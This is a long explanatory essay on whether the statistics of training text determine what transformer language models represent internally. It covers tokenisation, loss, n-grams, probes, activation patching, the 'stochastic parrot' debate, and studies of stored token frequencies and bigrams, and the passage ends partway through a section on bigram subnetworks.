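# Do the statistics of training text fix what language models represent internally?

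## Language models, corpus statistics and internal representations

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. For decades such programs used tables of counts. People counted how often each word followed each other word in a large collection of writing (a corpus), then turned the counts into probabilities. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are instead neural networks, which convert text into long lists of numbers and put those lists through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its predictions fit the corpus, without anyone entering the counts. Researchers then have to find out by experiment what the adjusted numbers do.

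Researchers can study a corpus by counting words, pairs of words and longer patterns, without examining the network. Those who have examined networks report internal patterns that vary with grammar, with places and dates, and in one much-studied case with the pieces on a game board. Researchers disagree about how far the counts determine what those internal patterns look like.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

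Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which may be words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives some odd examples: GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's has a single token for 940 but splits 941 into "9" and "41".

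How text is split into tokens also depends on counts. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe byte-pair encoding, a common method that starts with a vocabulary of single characters. The algorithm counts all adjacent pairs of tokens in a body of documents, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words tend to end up as one token and rare words as several.

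The training task is *next-token prediction*. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares this output with the token that came next. *N-gram Language Models* (Minneker, 2026) gives the example opening "The students opened their" and a prediction that includes the four words below (treated as single tokens for simplicity). The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it depends on which word comes next.

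| Next word | Predicted probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| books | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| laptops | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| minds | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| refrigerator | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

The loss is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1, and it climbs steeply as that probability approaches zero. The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The losses over a passage therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole passage.

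A model's average loss over many occurrences of an opening is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the words that follow. Say the opening occurs ten times in a corpus, followed five times by "books", three times by "laptops" and twice by "minds". A model that predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03. The loss rises to 1.10 if the model gives each word a probability of one third, and to 1.55 if it gives 0.9 to the most common word and 0.05 to each of the others. No prediction gets below 1.03, because the next word varies that much in the text.

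The numbers in the network, called its *parameters*, start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. An even guess across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 per token. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this billions of times on successive pieces of text. After this training in next-token prediction on a large corpus, developers of chat assistants add stages in which human rankings of the model's answers help shape its behavior.

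### What one can count in a corpus

A *corpus statistic* is any quantity computed by counting over the training text. The simplest is the frequency of a single token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) takes its examples from 9,332 queries to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley in the 1990s. In these queries, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" occurs 927 times.

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a *bigram* is a run of two. In the restaurant queries, "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Even bigrams carry several kinds of information. The word after "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective, which reflects English grammar. The probability of "chinese" after "want" is 0.0065, compared with 0.0011 for "english". Jurafsky and Martin attribute this difference to culture,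 since more people were looking for Chinese food.

Counts quickly become sparse as n grows. Jurafsky and Martin give bigram counts for eight words chosen because they go together, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. For an opening as long as "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", they write, even the entire web is too small to give good estimates. Storage no longer limits the length of the n-grams that can be counted. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can look up n-grams of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens, because it keeps a sorted index of positions in the text instead of a finished table of counts. But a context of a few hundred tokens will typically have occurred once, in which case its one continuation gets a probability of 1, or never, in which case the estimate is undefined.

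*Co-occurrence* is a looser statistic that records how often two words appear within the same short stretch of text, whether or not they are neighbours. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Later researchers used this idea to build *static word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers learned from co-occurrence. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so the list for "age" is close to the one for "epoch" and far from the one for "coffee". Millière and Buckner note that a word's list is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has one list for both the riverside and the lender.

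The most detailed of these statistics is the full probability distribution of the next token given a long context. It includes everything that the shorter counts capture and much that they miss. If a recipe lists three eggs and has used two of them by the fourth paragraph, "egg" is more likely than "eggs" to follow "add the remaining", but this cannot be learned from counts of the last three words. Next-token training pushes a network to approximate this full distribution. Because direct counts become too sparse at much shorter context lengths, the network has to produce probabilities for contexts that never occur in its corpus, using the same parameters that it uses for all other contexts.

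Language models approximate the low-order statistics (those of single tokens and short runs of tokens) early in training and fit more complex structure later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token of the input with a vector, or row of numbers, from a table called the *embedding*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It also adds information about the token's position. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

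From there on, each token position has its own running total, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes the current total as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a part known as an MLP. If x₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the two parts in each layer, then the stream after two layers is

x₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

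and so on upwards; GPT-3 has 96 layers. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it again.

*Attention heads* carry information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's stream. In "Maria dropped the vase and it", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "vase", which brings information about the vase to the position where the network predicts "shattered". The head uses separate calculations to set the weights and to determine what it copies. Each attention layer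 has several heads that run in parallel.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of *neurons*, typically four for each entry in the stream. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design turns negative sums into zero. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds that to the stream. Roughly speaking, heads move information around and neurons transform it. The survey by Barez and colleagues also associates MLPs with retrieving facts.

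After the last layer, the *unembedding* turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token position. Single entries in the residual stream need not mean anything by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of activations, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Two networks can therefore differ in nearly every number and still carry out the same computation.

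A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers represent the network as a graph, in which the nodes are heads, MLPs or smaller units and the connections show how information flows between them. A circuit is part of this graph. It can be as small as two heads in different layers, where the later head uses what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

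### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the text. To look for sentiment, they might run a few thousand product reviews through the network, record the activations at one layer, label each review as favourable or not, and train the probe to predict the label from the activation. They then test it on reviews that they held back. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one may learn to compute something that the network never uses, a concern that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces through the literature.

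If the probe predicts well, the property is *decodable* from the activations. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) says, probing measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether it has any causal role. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe an imaginary network whose activations fall into two parts. One part holds a model of the world, but the later layers take their input only from the other. A probe would find the model of the world, yet deleting it would not change the output. Probes can also succeed for reasons unconnected with the property, and researchers have designed controls to detect this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence that the information is absent. A different kind of probe might well have found it.

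Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the output, which is called an *intervention*. In activation patching, a common form described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), they save some of the network's activations from a run on one input and paste them over the corresponding activations during a run on another. Suppose the two inputs are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If pasting one activation from the France run into the Italy run makes the network answer "Paris", that activation carried information about the country that later layers used. The replacement can also be an average over many examples, a vector of zeros, or activations from a run on a deliberately corrupted input (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

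Probes and interventions work together. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property picks out a direction w in the space of activations, and a technique called amnesic probing removes whatever part of an activation h lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the removal leaves (0, 4). If the network's predictions then get worse, the deleted information was probably contributing to them, although the deletion may have damaged something else too. If the predictions stay the same, the network may or may not have been using the deleted information, because Barez and colleagues warn that it may hold the same information in a second place or reach the same output by another route.

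An older experiment, which Li and colleagues recount, shows both steps in a single case. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network (of an earlier design than the transformer) to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron predicted the sentiment of a review as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time, so sentiment was decodable from the network. The network then generated negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one, which is evidence that it used the neuron to produce its output. The neuron does not determine the next character by itself, and a later paper questioned how large a role it plays in prediction.

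The word *representation* is best reserved for a pattern in the activations that varies with some property and that later computation uses. Many papers use it more loosely, for anything a probe can decode.

Circuits have to pass similar tests. Researchers disable the proposed components to see whether the behaviour degrades, and they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from another input to see whether the behaviour persists. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly and stay small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

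## The argument that statistics constrain a network without being stored in it

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but making no reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. Many people have since taken the phrase to mean that a language model holds only the statistics of its training text.

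Bender, Gebru and colleagues knew that transformers were not n-gram programs. They noted that n-gram models usually look at five words or fewer, while a transformer's text can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. They attributed this coherence to the reader, because people interpret language by modelling the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when no person produced it. They argued that the text itself rests on no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They drew this conclusion about the inside of a network from its training data and a theory of communication, without examining activations. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, still reasons this way, using a thought experiment about an intelligent octopus that can learn only patterns in form because it has access only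 to the form of people's messages.

The phrase now covers several claims. David Manheim separates seven of them in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* and gives each its own verdict.

| Claim | What it asserts | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model is a set of transition probabilities between tokens | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Its apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
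| Unreasoning | Its internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It cannot update its beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social-normative | It cannot answer for its statements as a member of society does | Beyond refutation by engineering |
| Spiritual | It lacks some non-computational ingredient | Beyond any refutation |

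Manheim thinks the 2021 paper mixed the optimization-artifact, unreasoning and social-normative claims, although its most quoted sentence describes a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current state, with a fixed probability for each transition. The claim that language models are Markov chains is the one that bears on stored statistics. Manheim rejects it, arguing that transformers build internal representations, whereas a Markov chain has only transition frequencies.

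If a transformer reads at most 1,000 tokens, its predictions depend only on those tokens, so it behaves exactly like a Markov chain whose states are the possible 1,000-token contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 such contexts. The Markov description is true of the network's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't specify how the network gets from one to the other.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up that gap in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that the parrot literature confuses levels of optimization. Evolution optimized the human genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold a native language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. A person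 who has learned arithmetic this way does a sum by carrying the one, without thinking about reproduction or prediction. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, next-token training to predictive coding, and whatever the network has learned to arithmetic. His example of such learning is how Claude tracks line length to place line breaks, which involves curves in a six-dimensional space and does not resemble a count of line-break tokens.

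Alexander concedes that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, since next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction, not evolution. The comparison is also inexact because a network outputs a probability for every possible next token, so at least at the end of its computation it estimates a corpus statistic, whereas a person doing a sum doesn't end by estimating reproductive success. The analogy shows that the target of training need not appear in the intermediate steps, but not that it is absent from them.

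### The argument step by step

No single author sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several, it runs as follows.

1. Training lowers the loss as the network's predictions approach the conditional distribution of the text, meaning the probability of each next token given the tokens before it.
2. No network has room for a table of that distribution.
3. The network must therefore compute its predictions.
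4. A low loss does not reveal which computation produces them.
5. The statistics therefore act as a constraint on the network's circuits and are not the content of those circuits.

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend this general line of reasoning against colleagues who dismiss language models as string statistics. Those colleagues infer that a model trained on strings can only represent strings. Futrell and Mahowald reply that, by the same logic, people who learn a language by ear could only represent sounds. Assigning probabilities does not rule out structure either. A probabilistic context-free grammar assigns a probability to every sentence by building the sentence as a tree of phrases within phrases.

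### What training rewards

When a context recurs in the training text, a network minimises its loss by matching the frequencies of the continuations. But most long contexts occur only once, so a network that had memorised the entire corpus would predict their continuations with near certainty and have a training loss close to zero.

Developers do not want that network. They usually train on most of the text only once or a few times, so the loss mostly measures predictions for passages that are new to the network. This favours good predictions of how such text tends to continue. The "conditional distribution" in the argument is therefore an idealisation, meaning the frequencies one would count in an infinite corpus.

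Developers also train chat models further, which changes the target. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model without this extra training. GPT-2 continued with an invented career, in which the first president ever to resign under fire won election to Congress in 1887. Current chatbots answer the question because developers have trained them to follow instructions and give replies people approve of. One reader objected in a comment that such training merely shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model, the network before this extra training.

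Piper and the reader disagree less than they seem to. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), a chat model still works by predicting the next token, but instruction tuning and human feedback have changed the distribution it learned. Its probabilities no longer match the frequencies in the original corpus. The claim about training therefore holds for base models, which are also better for testing the rest of the argument.

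### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of probabilities for every possible bigram needs 50,000² entries, or 2.5 billion. A table for trigrams (runs of three tokens) needs 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, and one for runs of four needs 6.25 × 10^18. According to Millière and Buckner, large language models have between 10^10 and 10^12 parameters, so the trigram table would have between 125 and 12,500 entries for every parameter. It would also use only two tokens of context, while current models use thousands.

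In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called a Blockhead, that passes for an adult in conversation by retrieving answers that a large team has written in advance for anything a judge might ask. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence refutes it. No language model is a complete Blockhead, because the full table of answers would be too large for it to store.

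It refutes little else, because the full bigram table is a quarter the size of the smallest of these networks, and it compresses well. Suppose each token has one list of 1,000 numbers for when it comes first in a pair and another for when it comes second. We can then score any pair by multiplying the matching lists of its two tokens entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes 100 million numbers instead of 2.5 billion, but loses some accuracy. A transformer's embedding and unembedding have this same structure.

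Tables for longer runs are mostly empty, which also saves space. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. A corpus of that length contains at most 2 trillion different trigrams, or 1.6 per cent of the possible ones, and in practice far fewer, because common trigrams recur. A network could store the most frequent of them and leave out the rest. Networks do have the capacity to memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks reproduced the labels of millions of items that researchers had labelled at random, so there was no rule to find. No network can hold the full table, but one could still hold a compressed or partial table.

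### Computing with stored counts

Unseen contexts are a stronger reason than lack of space to think that networks compute probabilities rather than look them up. Even a search index like Infini-gram's has no counts for a passage that nobody has written before. A network still produces sensible probabilities for such a passage, so it must somehow work them out from the words in it.

A network might still use counts to work out its predictions. When a run of words was missing from the corpus, n-gram programmers' standard remedy was to back off to a shorter run. If "the purple refrigerator" never occurs, for example, the program uses what follows "refrigerator" instead. A transformer could do something similar more flexibly, using attention to choose which earlier words to combine. Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* explores this possibility by measuring how well rules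 built from simple n-gram statistics approximate a transformer's predictions. Where the fit is close, the rules describe the output well, but the network may compute it differently.

A weakness in the argument is its assumption that a network either computes a prediction or stores statistics, when a network can compute with stored statistics.

### Different computations with the same loss

Suppose every text in a corpus repeats "tick tock", always starting with "tick". One network looks at the last word, predicting "tock" after "tick" and "tick" after "tock". A second network ignores the words and tracks position, predicting "tick" in odd places and "tock" in even ones. Both have a loss of zero. Their predictions differ only on a text that breaks the pattern. After "tick tock tock", the first network predicts "tick" and the second predicts "tock".

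More varied data would rule out some of the possibilities. If half the texts started with "tock", a network that tracked only position would fail. But a network that combined position with the first word of the text would do as well as one that used the last word, and the two would still predict different words after "tick tock tock".

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that in real training, many parameter settings reach a similarly low loss, and some of them solve the problem in different ways that show up only on unfamiliar inputs. They call this underspecification. Some differences between settings are trivial, such as the new numbers that come from rotating the activations, but the argument depends on differences in the computation itself.

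Futrell and Mahowald discuss the example of English question formation. To turn "The dog that can swim has eaten" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Has the dog that can swim eaten?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and yields "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" The two rules agree on simple sentences like "The dog can swim." In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks of an older design to form questions, and the networks learned the cruder rule. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same dataset with a different training objective, and their networks learned the correct one. The training sentences were compatible with both rules, and the choice of objective determined which one the networks learned.

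Low loss fixes some of what happens inside a network. The unembedding turns identical vectors into identical probabilities, so a network that predicts well must have different final activations for any two contexts that call for different predictions. For some kinds of data, mathematicians have also proved that all the best solutions are equivalent. Where such an identifiability theorem applies, the premise that low loss does not determine the computation is false.

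A preference for simple solutions could have a similar effect. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such preferences arise. It deals with Bayesian inference, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data. Under certain technical conditions, the solution that wins after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

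n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the complexity of the solution. Say a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than that of a complicated one, and a λ lower by 50. The simple solution wins until n reaches about 670,000, and after that the complicated one does. If the losses are equal, the simple solution wins however much data there is. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and it remains a hypothesis that it shares this preference. If it does, networks trained on the same text might regularly arrive at the same circuit even though the text allowed others.

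### Stored, determined and merely constrained

The steps about table size and loss imply that a network *need not* store the statistics of its corpus. The final step is the stronger claim that it *does not*, which only experiments can establish, one statistic at a time. That step also leaves open how tightly the statistics constrain the network. Three terms help separate these questions.

A statistic is *stored* when some part of the network tracks its value and the network uses that part. In the Berkeley restaurant queries, "want" follows "i" with a probability of 0.33. Researchers could edit the queries so that this probability is 0.1 in one version and 0.6 in another, train a network on each, and look for a weight or activation that rises with it. They would then change that component in one network and check whether its predictions after "i" shift by the expected amount. The output alone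 is not evidence of storage, because any well-trained network will give "want" about the right probability. In the invented corpus of ticks and tocks, the two networks have the same outputs, but only the one that uses the last word, rather than tracking position, stores the bigram probabilities.

A representation is *determined* when the statistics of the data fix its form, apart from changes that make no difference, such as a rotation of the whole activation space. The best evidence would be a proof. Without one, researchers can train many networks on one corpus, with different random starting points and designs, and see whether the same form keeps appearing. If it appears only in transformers, it depends partly on the design. They can also alter the corpus and check that the form changes when the relevant statistic does, and only then. Such experiments are less common than studies of finished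 networks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes current research as mostly static, meaning that it can establish what a circuit computes but not which parts of the training text produced it.

The statistics *merely constrain* a representation when they rule out some forms but leave several open. Two networks are enough to show this if they have the same training data and equally low loss, but interventions reveal that they compute differently. Failing to find such a pair is weak evidence that the statistics determine the form, since the search may have covered only similar networks.

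Whether a network stores the statistics of its training text is a separate question from whether those statistics determine its representations or merely constrain them, so any combination is possible. A network might represent the season in a shape that word counts determine, without storing any of those counts. It might also store bigram probabilities in a format that the statistics constrain but don't determine, because many other formats would work equally well.

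### The sceptics' best reply

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and answer that a compressed record of word associations is still a record of statistics, just as a photograph saved as a smaller file is still a photograph. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) applies this view to successive GPT models up to GPT-5.1, then the newest. It argues that each version adds only scale and broader data, which improve the statistical approximation of language, and that the hidden reasoning before an answer is more token completion. This account leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now add, but the point about compression does not depend on it.

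Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the network compresses. A list of the squares of the first million whole numbers can be compressed into a smaller file that still records the list. It can also be replaced by an instruction to multiply each number by itself, which reproduces every entry without containing any of them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that representing the process behind the data is a useful way to compress it. They also expect the programs that networks learn to often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb, which is closer to the sceptic's view. Language has no formula as short as the one for squares, and much of it may consist only of associations.

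The reply also needs a definition of "statistics". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines a strong parrot hypothesis, which holds that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntactic patterns and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. If "similar patterns" includes the full distribution of the next token given any context, then every network that predicts well satisfies the hypothesis, whatever happens inside the network.

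Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, object similarly to the remark that a model only predicts the next token. They are writing about mental states, but their reasoning applies here too. The remark can displace another explanation only if the two are incompatible, and a model could predict what follows "2 + 2 =" by doing addition. The remark is also consistent with any output, so it can't be used to forecast which one a model will produce. The New Savanna blog post *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (2026) compares it to explaining a cathedral by its masonry, which can describe every block accurately without explaining the flying buttress. The post reports that when Claude was asked to retell a fairy tale with "XP-708-DQ" in place of the princess, it moved the whole story into space and turned the dragon into a rogue warship, but kept the role of each of the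 five paragraphs. "Word associations" might explain that result, but only if the explanation specifies which associations are involved and how the network combines them.

The sceptic can more easily defend the narrower claim that networks rely on associations between particular words even where these mislead. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots gave this answer even to altered versions in which the mother had died. A stored association between the riddle's wording and its usual answer would produce this mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Such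 errors are evidence that associations influence the answer, but they don't rule out other mechanisms in the same network. The narrower claim is most plausible for single tokens and bigrams, for which even the complete table of statistics would fit in the network.

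## Token frequencies and word pairs, which networks do store

A network can store every token frequency and a good approximation of every bigram probability, which are all the smallest possible transformer can learn.

### A transformer with no layers

Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no attention heads or MLPs. It passes the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding. No information moves between positions, so any two texts that end in the same token get the same prediction. The loss is lowest when that prediction matches the bigram probabilities, which give how often each token follows the current one in the corpus.

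Here is an invented corpus with a vocabulary of four words:

> hot tea hot tea cold milk cold milk hot tea cold tea hot milk cold milk hot

"Tea" follows "hot" three times and "milk" follows it once, so their probabilities after "hot" are 3/4 and 1/4. Counting the other pairs gives the full bigram table.

| Current word | Next: hot | Next: cold | Next: tea | Next: milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
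| cold | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| tea | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A network with no layers gives each word one list of numbers in the embedding and another in the unembedding. It can reproduce this table almost exactly with two numbers in each list.

| Word | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (5, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| cold | (5, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| tea | (−5, 0) | (1, 0.55) |
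| milk | (−5, 0) | (1, −0.55) |

The score for "tea" after "hot" is the dot product of the embedding of "hot" and the unembedding of "tea", which is 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.55 = 5.55. "Milk" scores 4.45, and "hot" and "cold" both score −5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.75 for "tea", 0.25 for "milk" and about 0.00002 for each of the other two. The first number in each list separates adjectives from drinks, and the second encodes the preference for hot tea and cold milk.

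This network stores the bigram probabilities in the strict sense, because its scores rise and fall with them and it has nothing else to predict from. The individual lists are less fixed than the scores, since doubling the first number in every embedding list and halving it in every unembedding list changes half of the network's numbers without changing its predictions.

Now suppose each list has only one number. To rule out an adjective after both "hot" and "cold", the network must give these two words embeddings with the same sign. But then, if it gives "tea" a higher probability than "milk" after "hot", it must do the same after "cold". The narrower network can still alternate adjectives and drinks, but it can rank the two drinks correctly after at most one of the two adjectives.

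The same kind of limit applies to real networks. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per list, which is its embedding width. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states the limit in terms of a matrix of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each word. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the rows can be built by scaling and adding. If the embedding width is less than the rank minus one, the network must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

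*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the top prediction can still be right. With two numbers per list, one can place the unembeddings around a circle, and an embedding that points at one word's unembedding gives that word the highest score. But the neighbouring words on the circle also get high scores, whether or not they are likely to come next.

Narrow lists seem to matter mainly in small models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that output layers of restricted rank, trained on the final activations of larger models, predicted noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a sample of natural text allowed a low-rank fit that the transformer did not fully use, so the width of its lists was not the only thing limiting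 it. This may not hold for larger samples.

### One layer of attention

A network with one layer of attention can also use earlier words. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer without MLPs as a bigram model combined with tables of *skip-trigrams*. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and the next token, such as "keep … in mind". One part of an attention head sets how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and another sets which next words "keep" makes more likely. Multiplying out the weights gives two tables for each head, each as large as a full bigram table.

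The head handles the three words as two separate pairs, which causes predictable mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "keep" promotes the same next words whichever current word attends to it. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. These errors are good evidence that the head uses separate pairs, since a full table of three-word counts would not produce them.

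Many of the large entries reflect copying, in which an earlier token raises its own probability of coming next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. A table in which nearly every token raises its own probability is closer to a general rule than to a record of thousands of separate counts.

The skip-trigram description is also not exact. Suppose a corpus contains only four texts: "Anna tea ? yes", "Anna milk ? no", "Ben tea ? no" and "Ben milk ? yes". Each skip-trigram adds some amount to the score of "yes" relative to "no". To predict all four answers, the contributions of "Anna" and "tea" must have a positive sum, and so must those of "Ben" and "milk". The sums for "Anna" and "milk" and for "Ben" and "tea" must be negative. This is impossible, because the two positive sums together contain the same four contributions as the two negative sums, so their totals must be equal.

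One attention layer with two heads can solve this. If "Ben" appears, the first head attends almost entirely to that name and copies nothing from it. Otherwise, it attends to the drink and promotes "yes" for tea and "no" for milk. The second head treats "Anna" the same way, but when she is absent it promotes "no" for tea and "yes" for milk. This works because a head's attention weights sum to one, so attending to a name takes attention away from the drink. The effect of "tea" therefore depends on which name appears in the text, and no entry in a skip-trigram table records that dependence.

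Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in an aside, but also write that skip-trigrams can be read directly from the weights. That works only if one knows which words tend to appear together. The objection is compatible with the weights storing associations between words, but not with treating the weights as a plain list of them.

### Token frequency in embeddings and neurons

Statistics are harder to find in larger models because they have many layers, but token frequency is the easiest. Across 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, a linear probe can recover the logarithm of a token's frequency from its embedding, typically with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation was highest for a small model trained only on Shakespeare, for which the frequencies were exact. For most of the others, the frequencies were estimated from a substitute corpus.

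This shows only that frequency can be decoded. Training rarely adjusts the embedding of a rare token, so rare tokens may stand out because they are still close to their random starting values. In GPT-2 Small, adding the frequency direction to the final activation shifted predictions towards common or rare words only when the added vector was very large.

Better evidence of use comes from Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, who looked for neurons that act on the output through token frequency. They used Pythia 410M, whose training corpus is public, so they could count the frequencies exactly. They then computed a list v with one entry for each token:

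v = log(frequency of the token) − average log frequency

If all tokens start with equal scores, adding v makes the softmax output exactly match the token frequencies. Adding a positive multiple of v to any other set of scores makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, and a negative multiple does the reverse.

Stolfo and colleagues first fixed a neuron in the last layer at its average value and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding constant the part of the scores that lies along v. For most neurons, this made little difference. For a few, it removed much of the effect on the loss, so these neurons had been acting largely through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues called them *token frequency neurons* and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

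One of these neurons suppresses common tokens when its activation rises, yet this moves the model's prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. This appears to happen because the model tends to give common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. If "the" made up 5 per cent of a corpus and the model gave it 8 per cent, lowering its score would bring the prediction closer to the frequency.

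These neurons seem to help the model hedge. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions are closer to the token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little guidance. Token frequency nearly meets the full definition of a stored statistic, because a fixed pattern in the weights follows it and removing a neuron's contribution changes the predictions. The remaining test is to train a second model on a corpus with different token frequencies and see whether the pattern changes to match.

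### Bigram subnetworks

In larger models, the residual stream still carries the embedding directly to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path holds bigrams that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched instead for the whole bigram table.

They kept the weights of trained models fixed and learned a mask that sets some of them to zero. They trained the mask so that the remaining weights would give bigram predictions, with a penalty for every weight kept. They never masked the embedding or unembedding. To measure success, they compared the reduced network's loss on each token with that of a bigram model.

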